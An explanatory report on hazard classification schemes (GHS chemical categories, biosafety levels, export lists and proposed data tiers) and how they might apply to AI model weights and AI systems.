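# Hazard classification for model weights and AI systems

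## What does a hazard classification do?

A hazard classification sorts things by the harm they could do and attaches rules to each group. Chemical regulators sort acids and solvents this way, laboratories sort pathogens, and export authorities list goods that need a licence to leave the country. AI developers have recently begun to grade their own models in a similar way, and some people want one public scheme to cover every developer's models.

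One such proposal in the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), asks federal agencies to write a "common hazard scale" for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills in Congress, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Such a regulator would need an agreed way to tell which models are dangerous.

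### Hazard and risk

A bottle of concentrated acid can burn skin whether it is in a locked laboratory cupboard or on a kitchen table in a house with a toddler. This capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it, is the acid's *hazard*. *Risk* is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, given the hazard, the exposure and the protections in place. Moving the bottle from the cupboard to the table greatly increases the risk but doesn't change the hazard.

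The European Environment Agency's *Introduction to Risk Assessment Concepts* also uses acid as its example. It says that if someone heavily dilutes the acid before anyone touches it, the risk becomes minimal but the chemical's hazardous property stays the same. That is right about the chemical, but the diluted liquid is a different mixture, and a chemical regulator may well put it in a lower class. So a thing's hazard can depend on its form. This will matter much more for AI models than for acid, because people alter and re-publish models all the time.

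Everyday speech blurs "hazard" and "risk". Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) points out in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk* that whether a substance poses a hazard or a risk can considerably change how people handle it. Under a United Nations rule, some substances that show explosive properties in an early test are not classified as explosives because they pass a later test in the form in which they are sold. Good packaging lowers the risk but doesn't make the substance inside any less explosive. The supplier should therefore still declare the explosive properties on the safety data sheet that goes to users, because somebody may unpack or repackage the substance.

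A scheme can classify things by hazard or by risk. The European Environment Agency describes a gradual move in environmental policy towards risk, partly because zero risk is often unobtainable or unnecessary. But classifying by hazard has an advantage for labelling, because the person who assigns the class need not know where the thing will end up. A manufacturer filling a drum cannot tell whether the buyer has a ventilated store or a damp shed, and can only label the drum with what is true of its contents. However, the buyer cannot learn from the class how dangerous the drum is in a particular building, and has to assess that on site.

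### The parts of a scheme

Every hazard classification scheme has three parts: the object it classifies, a *criterion*, and *handling requirements*. The criterion is the measurement or judgement that decides the object's *class*. The handling requirements are the rules on storage, access, transfer or use that apply because of that class. For petrol, the object is a liquid, the criterion is mainly the temperature at which its vapour will catch fire, and the requirements include putting a flame symbol on the container and keeping the petrol away from sparks.

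Four families of scheme will come up repeatedly.

| Family | Object | Criterion | Handling requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical categories | Substances and mixtures | Measured or estimated properties, such as how easily a liquid ignites | Labels and data sheets, with storage and transport rules built on them |
| Biosafety levels | Pathogens and the laboratory work done on them | Expert judgement of how badly an organism harms people, how it spreads and whether treatment exists | Laboratory design, equipment and working practice |
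| Export-control lists | Goods, software and technical information | A match with the description on the list | A licence before the item goes to certain countries or buyers |
| AI capability tiers | A model, usually graded by its own developer | Tests and judgement of whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Security for the model's files and limits on who may use it |

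In some schemes, the class almost automatically determines how something is handled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts AI models into coloured zones, and the zone directly determines the safeguards and oversight. In biosafety, classification and handling are more separate. The US National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026), which presents a draft biosafety policy, lists organisms' risk groups and the containment requirements as separate pieces of guidance.

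The hazard alone also doesn't determine how strict the handling should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's reasons for the security it gives to models at different thresholds. The developer sets "security level 2" for a model that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build and a leak could be highly damaging. Where automated cyber-defence and social adaptation might soften the effects of a leak, it thinks higher security would probably sacrifice too much innovation to be worthwhile. At the top of its scale, it recommends exceptional security despite the loss of innovation. At each threshold the developer has weighed the harm of a leak against the drawbacks of tighter security, and another developer or a government could weigh them differently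 for the same model.

### What there is to classify in AI

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long chain of arithmetic. The *architecture* is the plan of that arithmetic. The *model weights* are the numbers used in it, which a computer adjusts over and over during training until the outputs improve. A working model needs both. The architecture may take only a few pages of code, but the weights are expensive to produce, and they are what a thief would want.

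Model weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored in ordinary files. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The work that went into producing the weights is usually measured by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists.

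A *model artifact* is any file that holds a model or part of one. Examples include the full set of weights and training checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. A compressed copy is also an artifact. It stores each weight less precisely, so at half a byte per weight, the same 140 gigabytes shrink to 35. Add-ons from later training count too, and are often small files of adjustments that do nothing until someone combines them with the weights they were made for. A *derived model* is a model made from another one by further training, compression, merging two models into one, or imitating the first model's outputs. Someone with enough of those outputs can imitate a model without having its files.

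Most people never touch any of these files. They use an *AI system*, which is a model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards and the service through which people reach it. The two are easy to confuse because a company often sells both under one name. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, sorted into three tiers of risk. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers runs between 6 October and 5 November. Most of the results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November. An outside tester cannot tell whether the weights changed or only something around them, such as a filter or an instruction. Many people would welcome more answers to harmless questions, but anyone who had classified that service in October by what it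 would answer would have had to reassess it within weeks.

Safeguards make a system less dangerous than its bare weights, while tools can make it more dangerous. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and counts this as a reason against very costly security for the weights. A US government glossary instead puts the emphasis on the underlying model. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, uses the term *dual-use foundation model* for a broadly capable model that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire chemical or biological weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks. The term applies even if users receive the model with technical safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. The rule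 on explosives treats packaging in the same way.

A model's *release condition* is how its developer makes it available, whether for internal use, to vetted users, as a public service or as open weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the files and people send requests to its servers. A model can pass through several release conditions. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, vetted security partners first tried GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. The developer then broadened access, including through an API (a connection that lets other people's software use the model), and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

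Under the definitions above, moving the same weights from one of these stages to the next changes the risk but not the hazard, just as moving the bottle of acid does. The last move can't be undone, because a supplier can't recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied the way it could recall a drum. According to the same framework, restricted access and controlled deployment stop working once the weights are public, leaving only the model's safety training. The remaining risk depends largely on whether that safety training survives when somebody trains the model further.

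### What a standard scheme is meant to gain

The chemicals field has the clearest statement of what standard classes are for. The United Nations' *Globally harmonized system of classification and labelling of chemicals (GHS)* groups chemicals by type of hazard and sets common labels and data sheets. A leaflet from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, gives four purposes: to protect people and the environment through warnings that readers in any country can understand, to give a legal framework to countries without one, to reduce the need for testing, and to make trade easier. Most of these purposes also apply to AI, at least as ambitions.

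First, a hazard classification makes labels comparable across producers, so two factories that sell acetone put the same flame symbol on the drum. AI developers that test their models for biological danger may produce results that nobody can compare, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports these differences and adds that existing European requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document these risks. A common scale would at least let a regulator or customer find out which of two models is more dangerous.

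A developer that knows beforehand what each class will require can also build secure storage before it has a model that needs it. American developers lack that knowledge. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that it had not published the text. The chemical system is public and updated on a regular cycle. A standing sub-committee maintains it, revises it in the light of experience, and tries to keep it stable enough that countries will adopt it (United Nations, 2024). A shared text can also bring other rules into line. After the UN issued new editions of its chemical and dangerous-goods rules, the main international codes for sea, air, road, rail and inland waterways all changed to match from 1 January 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

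The third gain, and perhaps the most interesting for model weights, is safe transfer between parties who do not know each other. A drum of chemicals may go from a factory to a haulier, a port, a warehouse and a workshop, and everyone along the way can read the label instead of testing the contents or trusting the manufacturer's character. Open-weight models travel similarly. A developer posts the weights, a hobbyist compresses them and posts the result, a start-up in another country trains that copy further, and a hospital buys the product. What the hospital knows about the model's dangers depends on what each of the others chose to write down. If a class stayed accurate along the whole chain, the start-up could rely on it and skip biological tests that it has neither the money nor the experts to run. This is the reduction in testing that UNITAR describes, but it is far from certain that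 a class would stay accurate through all those changes.

Critics fear three failures. A scheme may place models in higher classes than their hazard warrants (*over-classification*) and so keep useful models from people who would do no harm with them. Developers may game the criterion, for instance by doing too little *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools, computing time or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. The classes may also fail to match what models can do, so that a dangerous model ends up in a low class or two equally capable models end up in different classes.

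Can a hazard class attach to a model artifact and travel with it, as a label travels with a drum of solvent? The drum's label stays accurate because the solvent does not change in transit. Model weights also arrive unchanged, but the recipient can retrain them, connect them to new tools or remove their safety training the same day.

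## How are chemicals classified?

The UN's Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is a document of several hundred pages that governments copy, in whole or in part, into their own law. The UN publishes a new edition every two years, most recently on 12 September 2025 (Trace One, *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*). *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates*, by García Couto (2025), the secretary of the UN sub-committee in charge, lists the main changes. They include guidance on identifying skin allergens without animal tests and a new category for chemicals that contribute to global warming. The list does not include the rules on acute poisoning.

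### From hazard to label

The GHS covers 17 kinds of physical hazard, such as explosives and flammable liquids; ten kinds of health hazard, such as acute toxicity, skin corrosion and cancer; and two environmental hazards, harm to water life and harm to the atmosphere. The UN calls each kind a "hazard class" and divides most classes into numbered categories, with Category 1 the most severe. A full classification includes the class and the category, as in "acute oral toxicity, Category 3". One substance can have several classifications, and petrol, for example, is both a flammable liquid and a carcinogen.

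Once a supplier knows the category, it looks up the label in a table and has little say in the wording. The label carries a pictogram (a black symbol in a red diamond), the signal word "Danger" or "Warning", a fixed sentence about the hazard, such as "Toxic if swallowed", and standard phrases about precautions, such as wearing gloves. Workplaces also receive a *safety data sheet*, which has 16 sections in a fixed order, covering topics such as the product's identity, hazards, first aid, storage, disposal and transport. Firefighting advice is always in section 5, so a fire crew can find it quickly on any supplier's sheet.

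The classification covers only the hazard. The United Nations leaves exposure limits for workers and methods of risk assessment to national authorities. For example, a factory worker who handles sacks of a toxic drug ingredient should see the GHS label. A patient who takes the drug as a tablet normally gets a leaflet instead, because a drug regulator has already decided that the risk of the prescribed dose is acceptable. There is some overlap between hazard and risk, as an annex to the GHS describes consumer labels that depend on the likelihood of injury.

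### How poisonous is it?

Acute oral toxicity is the easiest hazard to follow from test to label. The basic measure is the *LD50*, the single dose that would kill half of the animals in a test, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. An LD50 of 50 mg/kg means 15 milligrams for a 300-gram rat. If people were exactly as sensitive as rats, it would mean 3.5 grams for a 70-kilogram adult.

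The GHS uses an *acute toxicity estimate* (ATE), which is the LD50 if the supplier has one. Otherwise, the supplier derives a figure from other evidence, such as human accidents or some newer tests that use fewer animals and look for clear signs of poisoning.

| Category | ATE by mouth (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
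| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Categories 1 and 2 have the same label. Category 1 is separate mainly because transport authorities already used its cut-off to decide how strong packaging must be. Category 5 is meant for substances that could harm vulnerable people, and the UN discourages animal tests in that range. The five categories are a compromise between older national and transport systems. The skull disappears from the label between 290 and 310 mg/kg, although no new effect on the body begins there.

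### Mixtures that nobody has tested

Most products are mixtures, and testing every one would be slow, expensive and hard on rats. If someone has tested the whole mixture, the supplier uses that result. If not, but there are good data on similar mixtures and on the ingredients, the supplier can apply what the GHS calls *bridging principles*. Without such data, the supplier calculates an ATE for the mixture from its ingredients:

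100 / ATEmix = sum of (Ci / ATEi)

Here Ci is the percentage of each ingredient and ATEi is that ingredient's acute toxicity estimate. Suppose a cleaning fluid contains 10% of an ingredient at 50 mg/kg, and the rest is water. Water adds nothing to the sum, so 100 / ATEmix = 10 / 50 = 0.2, and ATEmix = 500 mg/kg. This makes sense because 500 mg of the fluid contains 50 mg of the ingredient. The pure ingredient is in Category 2, "Fatal if swallowed", while the fluid is in Category 4, "Harmful if swallowed".

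With several poisons, the formula adds up the fraction of a lethal dose that each one supplies. If the manufacturer replaces some of the water with 40% of an ingredient at 200 mg/kg, the sum becomes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the ATE falls to 250 mg/kg, which is Category 3. Each ingredient then supplies half of a lethal dose. The formula only adds the poisons' effects, so the result will be wrong if one of them makes the other more dangerous.

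Missing information can change the result a lot. If the manufacturer knows only that the 10% ingredient is in Category 2, the GHS gives a stand-in value of 5 mg/kg, at the bottom of the category's range. The first calculation then becomes 10 / 5 = 2, and the ATE is 50. The same fluid, which is 90% water, is now in Category 2 and has a skull on its label. This over-classification is deliberate, and it gives suppliers a reason to find out the real value.

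When ingredients of unknown toxicity make up more than 10% of the mixture, the supplier subtracts their percentage from the 100 in the formula. If half of the cleaning fluid is an untested liquid, the formula becomes (100 − 50) / ATEmix = 0.2, and the ATE is 250 instead of 500. In effect, the supplier assumes the unknown half is as toxic as the known half. The supplier must also state on the label or data sheet what percentage of the mixture is of unknown toxicity.

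The bridging principles let suppliers avoid both tests and calculation in a few cases, of which these are the main ones:

- **Dilution.** A tested mixture may keep its category when someone dilutes it with a liquid that is no more toxic than its least toxic ingredient and doesn't affect the others. The supplier can instead use the formula, which may give a milder category.
- **Batches.** A new batch from the same manufacturer has the category of the tested batch, unless there is reason to think the toxicity has changed.
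- **Concentration.** A Category 1 mixture stays in Category 1 when someone makes it stronger.
- **Interpolation.** If two tested mixtures with the same ingredients are in one category, a third whose concentrations lie between theirs is in it too.
- **Similar mixtures.** A supplier may swap one ingredient for another of equivalent toxicity in the same concentration, provided neither affects the toxicity of the rest.

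Each principle depends on knowing which changes can make a mixture more toxic, and any similar rule for AI models derived from other models would depend on knowing which changes can make a model more hazardous.

### Where harmonization stops

Countries don't have to adopt the whole GHS. The UN treats each kind of hazard, and each category within it, as a *building block* that a government may use or leave out. But governments may not move the cut-offs, and if they adopt a category, they must also adopt every more severe category of the same hazard. The European Union leaves out Category 5, the mildest category of acute toxicity, and the EU rules in REACHOnline's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* have only the other four. A liquid with an oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg therefore carries the warning "May be harmful if swallowed" in a country that uses Category 5, but no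 warning about acute oral toxicity in the EU. Transport rules similarly have not covered long-term effects such as cancer, because a lorry driver's contact with the cargo is brief.

Countries also use different editions of the UN system. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, matched its rules mainly to the seventh edition, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. A hazard that the UN added in the eleventh edition may take years to appear on American labels, or may never appear.

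Even within one country, two suppliers can classify the same substance differently. There is no worldwide list of classified chemicals, and in its programme for 2025 and 2026 the sub-committee plans only to assess whether to develop one. For some substances the EU sets a *harmonised classification*, which binds every supplier, but otherwise suppliers generally have to work out the category themselves, and they may have little evidence. Fermentek, for example, supplies aflatoxin G2, a poison that moulds produce. In its *Safety Data Sheet Aflatoxin G2* (2024), it says that it considers the toxicity insufficiently studied and that it estimated missing values from closely related compounds where possible. It chose Category 2 for oral toxicity. A competitor that compared the toxin with other relatives might choose Category 3 in an equally official-looking data sheet.

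Even chemicals with good data can be classified inconsistently. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) gathered results for up to 2,441 chemicals with more than one database entry. On average, a repeat study gave the same hazard category only about 60% of the time. The chemicals' structure, physical properties and uses didn't explain the disagreement, so the cause was probably ordinary variation between animals or test procedures.

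A single LD50 has an estimated uncertainty of ±0.24 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A chemical with a measured value of 300 mg/kg could therefore be anywhere from about 170 to 520. Category 3 runs from 50 to 300, so only results between about 87 and 173 are clearly inside it. Two honest suppliers who each rely on a valid test can easily end up with different labels.

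### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in many paints, plastics and toothpastes. The dispute over its EU classification lasted more than nine years and was partly about what it means for a substance to be hazardous in itself.

The General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) describes how the EU classified titanium dioxide. In May 2016 the French health and safety agency ANSES proposed classifying it as a Category 1B carcinogen by inhalation, meaning that experts presume it can cause cancer in people. In September 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee chose Category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The European Commission followed the committee in a regulation dated 4 October 2019 and published in the EU's official journal on 18 February 2020. The regulation applied from 1 October 2021, according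 to MSDS-Europe's *Titanium dioxide, a misinterpreted dyestuff*.

The classification covered only powder in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less across, small enough to breathe in. According to a note to the regulation, the hazard arises when someone inhales so much dust that the lungs can no longer clear it properly. The suspected mechanism is that particles build up and inflame the lungs, which eventually leads to tumours.

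Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and on 23 November 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification on two grounds. The first concerned a single animal study on which the committee had relied heavily. The study's results would mean little if the animals' lungs had been overloaded with dust, so the committee calculated the dust's volume from its mass and density. It used the density of separate particles, but the particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense and take up more room. *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) reports that the judges found the committee's conclusion about the overload implausible.

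The second ground was that EU law allows a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The General Court read this as a property the substance has "in and of itself". The judges found that titanium dioxide failed this test because the danger came only from particles of a certain form and size, in a quantity large enough to overload the lungs.

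France and the Commission appealed. On 6 February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the higher court before it rules, recommended overturning the judgment. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, quotes her view that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta also wanted "intrinsic properties" read broadly, to include hazards from a substance's form, physical state or use.

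On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals and upheld the annulment, on narrower grounds than the General Court had given. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was right. But it was entitled to find that the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, and that was enough to annul the classification. The Court of Justice did not rule on the intrinsic-property question, because the General Court had addressed it only for completeness.

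The judgment satisfied few people outside industry. Kila, a lawyer at a firm that advises companies on EU regulation, calls it a significant win for industry, partly because it heads off bans or restrictions the classification might have led to. *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, by the campaign group foodwatch, calls the ruling contradictory and predicts that it will encourage more lawsuits. Bailleux, in a commentary on the case, thinks the Court of Justice used conceptual distinctions to avoid a real review of the science.

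On the question the Court of Justice left open, the General Court's point about quantity seems weak. Every poison is harmful only in sufficient quantity, and the acute toxicity categories are themselves defined by quantity. Its point about form is stronger, because other dusts that dissolve poorly appear to have the same effect. If so, the hazard comes from breathing fine dust, and singling out titanium dioxide is a little arbitrary. However, under a United Nations footnote, classification must sometimes consider properties such as a substance's physical state, and a worker opening a sack of fine powder needs the warning whichever theory is right. Model weights will raise a similar difficulty, because they do nothing until somebody runs them.

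The annulment does not establish whether a particular use of the pigment is safe. The EU has banned titanium dioxide from food since August 2022 for a different reason. Its food safety authority could not rule out damage to genetic material, as BfR's *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide’s classification as “probably carcinogenic when inhaled”* explains. Medicines may still contain it, and BfR expects no harm from its use in sunscreen creams.

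### What the system depends on

Despite the disagreement over categories, toxicity tests are good at telling strong poisons from weak ones. The LD50 values that Karmaus and colleagues collected range from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, a 500,000-fold difference, and most results were within a factor of ten of the middle value for the same chemical. Tests of eye irritation in rabbits are most reliable for harmless substances. In an analysis of 491 substances in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, repeat tests gave the same result 94% of the time for substances that needed no classification, 73% for the most damaging category, and only 16% for the mildest category of irritant. Repeat tests can therefore support a few broad categories much better than many narrow ones.

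A test result also stays useful for a long time because the substance doesn't change. Next year's acetone will be as flammable as this year's, and the rule on batches depends on that. When a product does change, a chemist can usually say what changed and by how much, and then use the mixture formula.

That formula works only because toxicologists can measure a dose. A milligram per kilogram means the same in every laboratory, so suppliers can add up the contributions of different poisons. The GHS classifies carcinogens as known, presumed or suspected, depending on the strength of the evidence. When the French agency proposed Category 1B for titanium dioxide and the committee chose Category 2, they differed over how convincing the evidence was, and neither category indicates how much dust it takes to cause a tumour. Suppliers can't put a judgement like that into the formula, so the GHS uses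 fixed percentages for mixtures that contain carcinogens.

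## How do biosafety levels work, and how have they been applied to AI?

Microbes are harder than poisons to classify by dose, because they multiply. Microbiologists can estimate an *infectious dose*, the number of organisms that would infect half of the people exposed to them. But that number doesn't show how ill those people will become or how many others they will infect. Biosafety experts therefore rely heavily on judgement. They also use two scales, one for organisms and one for laboratories, which people often confuse because both run from 1 to 4.

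### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sort organisms into four *risk groups*. Risk Group 1 contains organisms that do not make healthy adults ill. Those in Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease for which a treatment may exist, and Group 4 organisms cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually none. Despite its name, a risk group mostly describes hazard, because it doesn't depend on where the organism is kept. The treatment criterion fits this description less well, since a new drug could justify a lower group for an organism that has not changed.

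A *biosafety level* (BSL) is a set of handling requirements for a laboratory. Each level adds to the controls of the one below. The standard American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produces with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The guide is officially advisory, though the CDC recognises that some people use it as regulation.

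| Level | Typical work | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Work on an open bench, with handwashing, no food or drink, and regular cleaning of surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, mainly through cuts, splashes or swallowing, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, warning signs, staff trained to handle the particular microbe, and a safety cabinet for any step that could splash or create an aerosol |
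| BSL-3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in a safety cabinet, entry through two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| BSL-4 | Exotic microbes that often kill and usually have no treatment, such as Ebola virus | An isolated building or zone, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered air, and a shower on the way out |

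An aerosol is a cloud of particles small enough to float in the air and reach the lungs. A safety cabinet is a ventilated workspace that draws these particles away from the worker and filters them out.

An organism's risk group often matches the biosafety level at which people handle it, but it doesn't have to. The trade magazine Lab Manager explains that a risk group has no practical effect on its own and is only an input to a risk assessment. If an institution's biosafety committee chooses a level that differs from the risk group, the work follows the committee's decision. CDC calls its core principle "protocol-driven risk assessment". The laboratory first considers how dangerous the organism is, then what could go wrong in the planned procedures, and then chooses a level.

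### The same bacterium at two levels

The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in Risk Group 3, but George Washington University's *Tuberculosis (TB)* recommends BSL-2 for some work with it and BSL-3 for the rest. A technician may handle a patient's sample at BSL-2 if the procedure doesn't create an aerosol. Growing the bacteria requires BSL-3. A culture usually contains far more bacteria than a sample, and shaking or spinning it can throw them into the air. The university also recommends fixing bacteria to a glass slide with a warming tray instead of a flame, presumably because a flame can make the liquid spatter. Small quantities of the weakened strain in the BCG vaccine need only BSL-2.

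Canada has a similar arrangement. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosafety Directive for Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex (MTBC)* explains that many controls at containment level 3 exist to stop airborne infection. Work unlikely to create aerosols, such as diagnosis, can therefore sometimes be done at a lower level. The agency sets out the reduced requirements in a licence, permit or directive, so the laboratory doesn't make that decision alone.

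The level can also be adjusted upwards. In Labster's *Summary of biosafety level*, an organism that would normally need BSL-2 moves to BSL-3 for an experiment that creates highly concentrated aerosols. Drug resistance can also be a reason to raise the level, because a strain that resists the usual drugs calls for more caution than a treatable strain of the same species.

### WHO drops the numbered levels

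The World Health Organization (WHO) has used risk groups and numbered levels in its biosafety manual since the 1980s. The foreword to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) acknowledges that this led to the misconception that an organism's risk group directly corresponds to the laboratory's biosafety level. WHO's main objection is that the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

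The new edition replaces the four levels with three sets of measures. Every laboratory must meet the *core requirements*, even when the risk is minimal. A laboratory adds *heightened control measures* when a risk assessment shows that the core requirements cannot make the risk acceptable. *Maximum containment measures* are for very dangerous work, especially where an escape could be catastrophic. In the five-step assessment, staff gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy, put measures in place, and review them later. A laboratory can therefore add only the measures its work needs, instead of building everything on a BSL-3 list.

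WHO gives several other reasons for the change. A review of recent laboratory infections found that human factors, rather than engineering failures, caused most of them. Staff had pricked themselves with needles, worn the wrong protective equipment or lacked training, and better ventilation would not have prevented much of that. Many diagnostic laboratories also once had to grow a pathogen to identify it, but now they can detect its genetic material with a test such as PCR, which is much safer. In WHO's (2021) example of COVID-19, people do rapid tests outside laboratories, while isolating the live virus calls for heightened measures. WHO also wants poorer countries to be able to run safe laboratories without paying for equipment that their work doesn't need.

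WHO also describes a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which it says poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. The example shows why knowing the organism isn't enough to choose the controls, although saying there is no risk is a little too strong, since someone could drop the vial.

The new approach works less well as a standard scheme. A visitor or funder who sees "BSL-3" knows roughly what equipment to expect, whereas "heightened control measures" could mean one extra precaution or a dozen. Two laboratories doing the same work may also reach different conclusions. WHO asks for standardised assessments so that the results are comparable, but a laboratory with little money still has a reason to decide that its risks are acceptable. The American manual kept its four levels in the edition published the same year.

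### Grading the training data

AI developers have also borrowed from biosafety, most directly in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which apply the idea to whole models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs) for the pathogen data that goes into models, graded by how much the data could help an AI system learn dangerous biological skills.

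They have some evidence that the data matter. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people), and the model did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. A team that included some of the proposal's authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), the added data covered 110 viruses and the resulting ability was modest.

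| Tier | What the data could help an AI system learn | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour, and a record of each user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity | The BDL-1 controls, plus hardware keys, watermarks and monitoring across institutions |
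| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use | The BDL-2 controls, plus a secure research environment, decoy data and checks on how a user types |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from likely human-pandemic families more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The BDL-3 controls, plus facial recognition and a record of where the data came from |

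The largest difference in level is between sequences and measurements. A collection of viral genomes alone would be in BDL-1. Adding data on how easily each human virus spreads would move it to BDL-3, and measurements of enhanced variants with pandemic potential would be in BDL-4.

In the secure research environments required at BDL-3 and above, researchers send in code to run on the data instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. If someone trains a model there on highly hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues want the environment to block the export of the raw weights. The weights would then be restricted because of the data's class, before anyone had tested what the model could do. This may well be too cautious for a model that learned little, but the operators would not have to evaluate every model.

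Most biological data would be exempt because they belong in BDL-0. Regulators would also lift the rules for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives. The rules would cover only newly created data, which is practical because nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied. But this leaves a large gap, because someone could probably repeat the Evo 2 retraining with sequences from public databases. The scheme would therefore help most if the most important data are expensive measurements that nobody has made yet.

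The authors assume that such measurements are especially important but don't claim to have shown it. They call the scheme a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses that still need empirical validation. They also point out that several existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If models can learn enough from sequences, the lightly controlled BDL-1 would contain some of the most dangerous data, and the tiers would need revision. An obvious experiment is to train the same model with and without each type of data and compare what it can do.

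The criteria are also vague for now. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because non-experts then have to apply an uncertain standard. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something. To fix this, they propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board turn the definitions into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal.

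BDLs and BSLs have similar names but no fixed relationship, so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory. The proposal is closer to the old biosafety approach than to WHO's new one, because each tier has a standard list of controls. But each use of BDL-3 data must be approved, which lets a reviewer consider what the researcher plans to do.

### Grading the biological tools

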